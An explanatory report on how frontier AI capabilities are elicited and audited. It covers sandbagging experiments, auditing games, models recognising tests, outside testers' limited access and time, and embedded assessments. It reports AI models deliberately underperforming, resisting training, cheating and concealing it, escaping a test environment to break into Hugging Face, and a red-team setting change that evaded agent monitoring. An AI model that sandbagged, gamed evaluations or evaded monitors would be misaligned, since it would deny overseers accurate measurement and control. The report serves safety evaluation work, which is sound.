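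Evaluators who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that a grader marks correct. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to strengthen. Models can also deliberately resist this training, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found with reasoning models that researchers had trained to underperform.

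*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder "circuit-broken" type, in which further training disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code-writing tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

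A later experiment on the same two types of model gave a different result. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on the "base" version of the Mistral model, which was not trained as an assistant, and the "instruct" version, which was. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

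| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Putting five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected components | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

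On the password-locked models, both prompting methods did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, whose results also varied widely between trials. Having too few examples may partly explain this, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The researchers' own method, in the last row, finds the components whose coordination changes most when the model underperforms and trains adjustments only to those. No method was best on all four models, so an evaluator who used only one method would have underestimated at least one model.

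Le and colleagues also recovered abilities by setting part of the model's internal activity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. This regained between 94 and 101 percent of the lost accuracy on eleven password-locked models, but failed on the circuit-broken type. They found the honest value for the password-locked models by using the password, which a real evaluator would not have. They say an honest prompt or a few honest examples could serve instead, but an evaluator would first need a way to get honest answers from the model.

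### Finding out which models hide something

In those experiments, the researchers knew that each model had a hidden ability. A team led by AISI tested the harder problem of finding out whether a model has one (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging and three of which were harmless. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

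The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, it was confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was sandbagging. Unless its prompt contained a password, Cedar imitated a model about a ninth of its size, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The blue team was also 95 percent sure that a harmless model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small model to which the red team had added layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

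Prompting misled the blue team because Yew improved more than Cedar. The team had tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements.

Training on one correct example of each task worked much better. It restored Cedar's full performance and convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The other sandbagger, Oak, hid only its hacking ability, and only when the list of tools had its usual indentation. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on hacking tasks, and lowered its suspicion of Oak to 49 percent. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single hacking example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other kinds of tasks did little against selective sandbagging, so evaluators may need a correct solution for every kind of task they want to test.

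Some harmless models also improved after training, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the training mainly to remove sandbagging, which evaluators can do without knowing whether there was any. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. They had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they couldn't estimate how often each method fails.

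### Why more questions may not help

More testing can make up for a poor setup but not necessarily for sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task but, because of a bad prompt, succeeds only 3 percent of the time. The chance that it fails 100 independent attempts in a row is about 5 percent, so 100 failures are good evidence against this possibility. But a model that recognizes the test and sandbags would fail all 100, as would a model without the ability. To tell these two apart, evaluators have to change the method, for example by making the test look more like real use or by training the model on correct answers.

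Models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which were which. It then measured how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

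This experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, but this gives only a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues report that the rate of these mentions rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

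Models' awareness of being tested seems to have had little effect on their behavior so far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness affected its behavior only modestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht and colleagues that also found little effect. It also reports that one outside evaluator still declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

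Most of this evidence concerns whether models behave better during tests, and less of it concerns whether they hide abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could underperform on tests without detection when the company's researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so by choice. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

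### Leaving a margin

Other people may later draw out abilities that even a careful team missed. METR's example protocol therefore includes a safety margin, so that a developer acts before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. For example, if that level is completing 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer expects later improvements to add as many as 15 percentage points, it should strengthen its safeguards when a model completes 35 percent.

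METR has evaluators declare that the margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

The right size for the margin is hard to estimate. METR measured how much elicitation improved agents based on GPT-4, and warns that its estimate may be too high because it chose tasks of about the right difficulty for those agents. But METR also thinks that people with access to a model's weights could probably improve the agents much more. Newer models gain more from larger token caps than older ones did, so a margin based on old models may be too small. The margin may also be far too small for a sandbagging model, since Cedar concealed the whole difference between a large model and a small one.

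Developers' safety frameworks also rely on elicitation, because they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major AI companies planned to fine-tune models for these tests. Fine-tuning reduces the risk of missing an ability, but how well it works depends on the training examples. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests, because in their experiments examples from a weaker model had often left much of the ability hidden.

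### Excusing too many failures

Generous elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR acknowledges that this happens if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. METR also lets evaluators count spurious failures as successes, which can overstate capability even if they sort every failure correctly.

Suppose that 30 of 100 runs succeed, 40 end in spurious failures and 30 in real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the success rate from 30 to 70 percent. But only half of the 60 runs without a spurious failure succeeded. If the other 40 succeeded at the same rate once the evaluators had fixed the spurious failures, the overall rate would be 50 percent. Rerunning them takes more work, but it avoids giving credit for runs that would have failed anyway.

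Fine-tuning can also exaggerate a hidden ability. Training on one example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain probably came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. In the same study, most models scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe after training on one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they only had to repeat the moves.

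Some forms of help are also unrealistic for certain users. Someone who uses a model through a company's website usually can't retrain it, but someone who has stolen its weights can. A score after fine-tuning may therefore overstate the danger from the public product but fairly estimate the danger from theft. AISI's elicitation experiments account for the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers.

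The number of attempts should also fit the threat. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving a model credit if any of many attempts succeeds, where allowing many attempts is realistic, as in programming. In other cases, it suggests weaker techniques, such as taking the model's most common answer.

METR makes it harder for evaluators to discount a model's success than its failure. Evaluators who suspect that a model memorized a solution need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations, before they exclude the task, and an unusually high score isn't enough. They should change a task that seems too easy only if they find a clear bug or if people who repeat it find it much easier than before. They also may not lower the total score by choosing which runs to discard or repeat.

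These rules make it harder for a developer that wants to release a model to explain away dangerous results. They also mean that evaluators' mistakes will tend to make the final score too high. That is reasonable if missing a danger is worse than an unnecessary delay, but readers need to know how much the corrections changed the score. Evaluators could show this by publishing the score before and after they excused failures.

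## Outside testers with partial access and little time

Drawing out a model's abilities can take a small team a month and may require retraining the model. Outside evaluators who test a model before its release can rarely spend that long or retrain it, because the developer decides what they can access and for how long. In recent tests they have typically had between three working days and three weeks, usually without access to the model's internals. In several of their reports, they say they could not put an upper limit on what the model can do.

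### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model any input and read its output, but can't see how the model produced it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (its internal activity as it processes a prompt) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives each possible next word. The researchers also coined the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and uses the model.

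Developers now also give some testers the model's raw chain of thought and a version of the model without safeguards, neither of which Casper and colleagues list separately. Testers usually receive both through an API, which lets their software send prompts and collect replies.

| What the tester receives | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Run benchmarks and try out attacks |
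| Raw chain of thought | See whether the model plans to cheat or suspects a test |
| A version without safeguards | Measure abilities that refusals would hide |
| Word probabilities | Guide automated attacks |
| Permission to fine-tune | Search for dormant abilities |
| Weights and activations | Calculate stronger attacks and study what the model represents |
| Training data, code and the developer's test results | Trace a fault to its source and choose tests that the developer hasn't run |

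A null result from prompts alone is often weak evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Casper and colleagues illustrate how access to a model's internals might help, using the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can do no more than collect examples in which it doesn't pander. One who can also see its activations, the model's internal activity, can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may not hold the information it would need to pander.

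This is still a null result, since a better classifier might have succeeded. But it covers more ground than a list of harmless answers.

Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries needed, as in Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare harms from 500 answers. But testers can use some white-box methods without white-box access to the model under test. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on a model with public weights and then trying them on the closed models.

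*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also points out that the same tests work on any model, reflect how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues also consider black-box tests useful, so the disagreement is mostly about when an audit needs deeper access.

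### Auditors searching for a planted behavior

To measure how much access helps, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the process that scored it, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Techniques from the 2025 study include making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and giving it plain text to continue without the usual chat formatting. Because the model is then not writing as an assistant, it may reveal a secret it was trained to keep in that role.

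Four teams are too few to show how reliable such audits are. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. A game this small can't isolate the effect of access either. If one team has less access than the other three and exactly one team fails, there is a one-in-four chance that it will be the team with less access, even if access makes no difference. All four teams also examined the same model, and they can't play again now that they know the answer.

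Sheshadri and colleagues got around these problems by replacing the teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game without remembering earlier rounds. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behavior into a model in four ways, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses.

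At least one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs when it had only ordinary chat. The table shows its success rate when it also had one of several other tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
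| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. White-box tools, which do, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. Almost nothing worked on the hardest group of models, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

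The agent did not always use the right clue when a tool produced it. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. A white-box tool picked up internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could give the model plain text to continue, it never did.

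These results are weak evidence against white-box access for human experts, because Haiku is a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may close some of the gap between having a tool and using it well. The results also don't support limiting testers to a chat window, because the three best tools need control over the exact text the model receives, which public chat services generally don't offer. A tester negotiating with a developer may want to request that control before requesting the weights.

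The planted behaviors may also have been unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave recognizable traces. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might be harder to detect from the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that a model can show signs of scheming partway through training and then stop showing them. A tester who receives only the final version would miss those signs.

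### Testing windows

Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the figures they have published, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results. The table shows a selection of these figures and adds the testing times for two more recent models, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (a later METR summary, 2026).

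| Model | Date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
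| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The figures show no clear trend, and they may not be typical, since many outside tests have no published duration. Some figures cover how long testers had access, and others cover how long they worked. The tested version may also differ from the released one. For GPT-4.5, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development.

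A short window limits how much evaluators can learn more than it limits how many runs they can do. They can run hundreds of tasks at once if the developer allows it, but they have to read the results before they can improve the prompts or repair a broken tool. Ten business days is about half the time that METR's elicitation procedure calls for.

Limited time most affects tests that still have to be developed. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. This was more informative than a clean result from a hurried test would have been, because nobody could mistake it for evidence of safety.

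### What METR could conclude

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview and found that neither did better than the best public model it had already tested. But METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the two models could do.

METR had the same difficulty in June 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended task. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. But to find an upper limit by testing alone, METR would also have needed harder tasks, and extra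 days of access would provide those only if someone spent the time writing them.

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, including a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. The model's cheating still prevented a reliable measurement of its time horizon. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
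|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of the time, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed what it had done. OpenAI had detected such incidents and told METR about them, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

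This argument has some merit, but catching clumsy misbehavior is only weak evidence that a company would catch skilled misbehavior. The argument also makes a clean result very hard for outsiders to interpret. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't settle the matter, because settling it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Without that access, evaluators have to rely partly on what the developer tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests. This was a sensible use of ten days, and Anthropic's scores cover far more than METR could have tested. But the conclusion depends on whether the information Anthropic shared was accurate and complete.

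The developers also had some control over the reports. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but the companies provide the access and tokens it needs.

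A short test can seem like stronger evidence when a developer cites it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and adds that external testing was consistent with this. METR states in its summary that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, since a preliminary test can easily be consistent with a conclusion but too limited to confirm it.

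### Rules on time and rules on access

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code also says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

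By that measure, most of the windows in the table were too short. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks, or exactly 20 business days, before its release. UK AISI had less than a sixth of that time with Opus 4.6.

A rule on how many days testers get leaves open what they may do in that time. A developer could offer 20 days of ordinary chat, or an afternoon of full access to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes three levels of access under the EU code. According to the paper, companies could already provide the second level. The third includes experimental white-box methods and would probably take more than 20 business days, so testers with greater access may also need more time.

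The United States has a voluntary framework for government testing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order called for the government to have access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That is a maximum of about 21 business days, whereas the similar European figure is a minimum. The framework gives access to the government, which doesn't necessarily help independent evaluators.

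Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the government cleared GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day METR published its inconclusive measurement. He objects that this kind of check assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. More testing time would not remove that problem, though access to the model's reasoning or internal activity might help evaluators detect when its behavior differs.

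Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The audit could find that a company has broken its own safety procedures, which testing the model alone might never show. But it can't replace testing the model, because a company can follow its procedures and still miss a dangerous ability.

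*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access depends on developers' discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. It cites tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the American and British government institutes as examples of deeper access.

### Working inside the company

Developers have understandable reasons to limit access. An attacker who steals an evaluator's password might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. Evaluators may learn trade secrets and later work for a competitor. Their findings may embarrass the company or become evidence in a lawsuit. Supporting evaluators also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, often just before a release.

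Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the security risk. A developer could let auditors run white-box methods through an API that never releases the weights. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors given unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors do in other industries.

Charnock and colleagues develop the last idea into "embedded assessments", in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. Working on-site keeps sensitive credentials off the internet, but evaluators may overhear or see more than they need. The researchers propose company-owned devices, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

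In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the monitoring software misclassify an agent's activity, which would probably then go unmonitored. A bug had also left the work of some subordinate agents unmonitored. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send prompts to the model could not have found it.

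The second trial shows that evaluators can work on site and still have only partial access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate, planning to stay two days but staying six. They could not prompt the model involved, which even a black-box tester can do. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

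Even full access does not guarantee that evaluators will find a problem. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic knew to be reward-seeking, meaning it pursued high scores for their own sake. The model readily joined a simulated attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove only sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. METR has already done something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where noted,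 the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

As one way to reassure developers, the researchers suggest that a contract could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would weaken the results. If companies withdrew mainly after bad findings, the published reports would look better than the full set of assessments, and readers would need to know how many assessments had ended early.

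Developers can also act on an inconclusive test without waiting for a better one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If developers consistently added safeguards when tests were inconclusive, a short testing window would be less dangerous. They would also have a reason to give testers more time and access, since a more thorough test might show that some of the safeguards were unnecessary.
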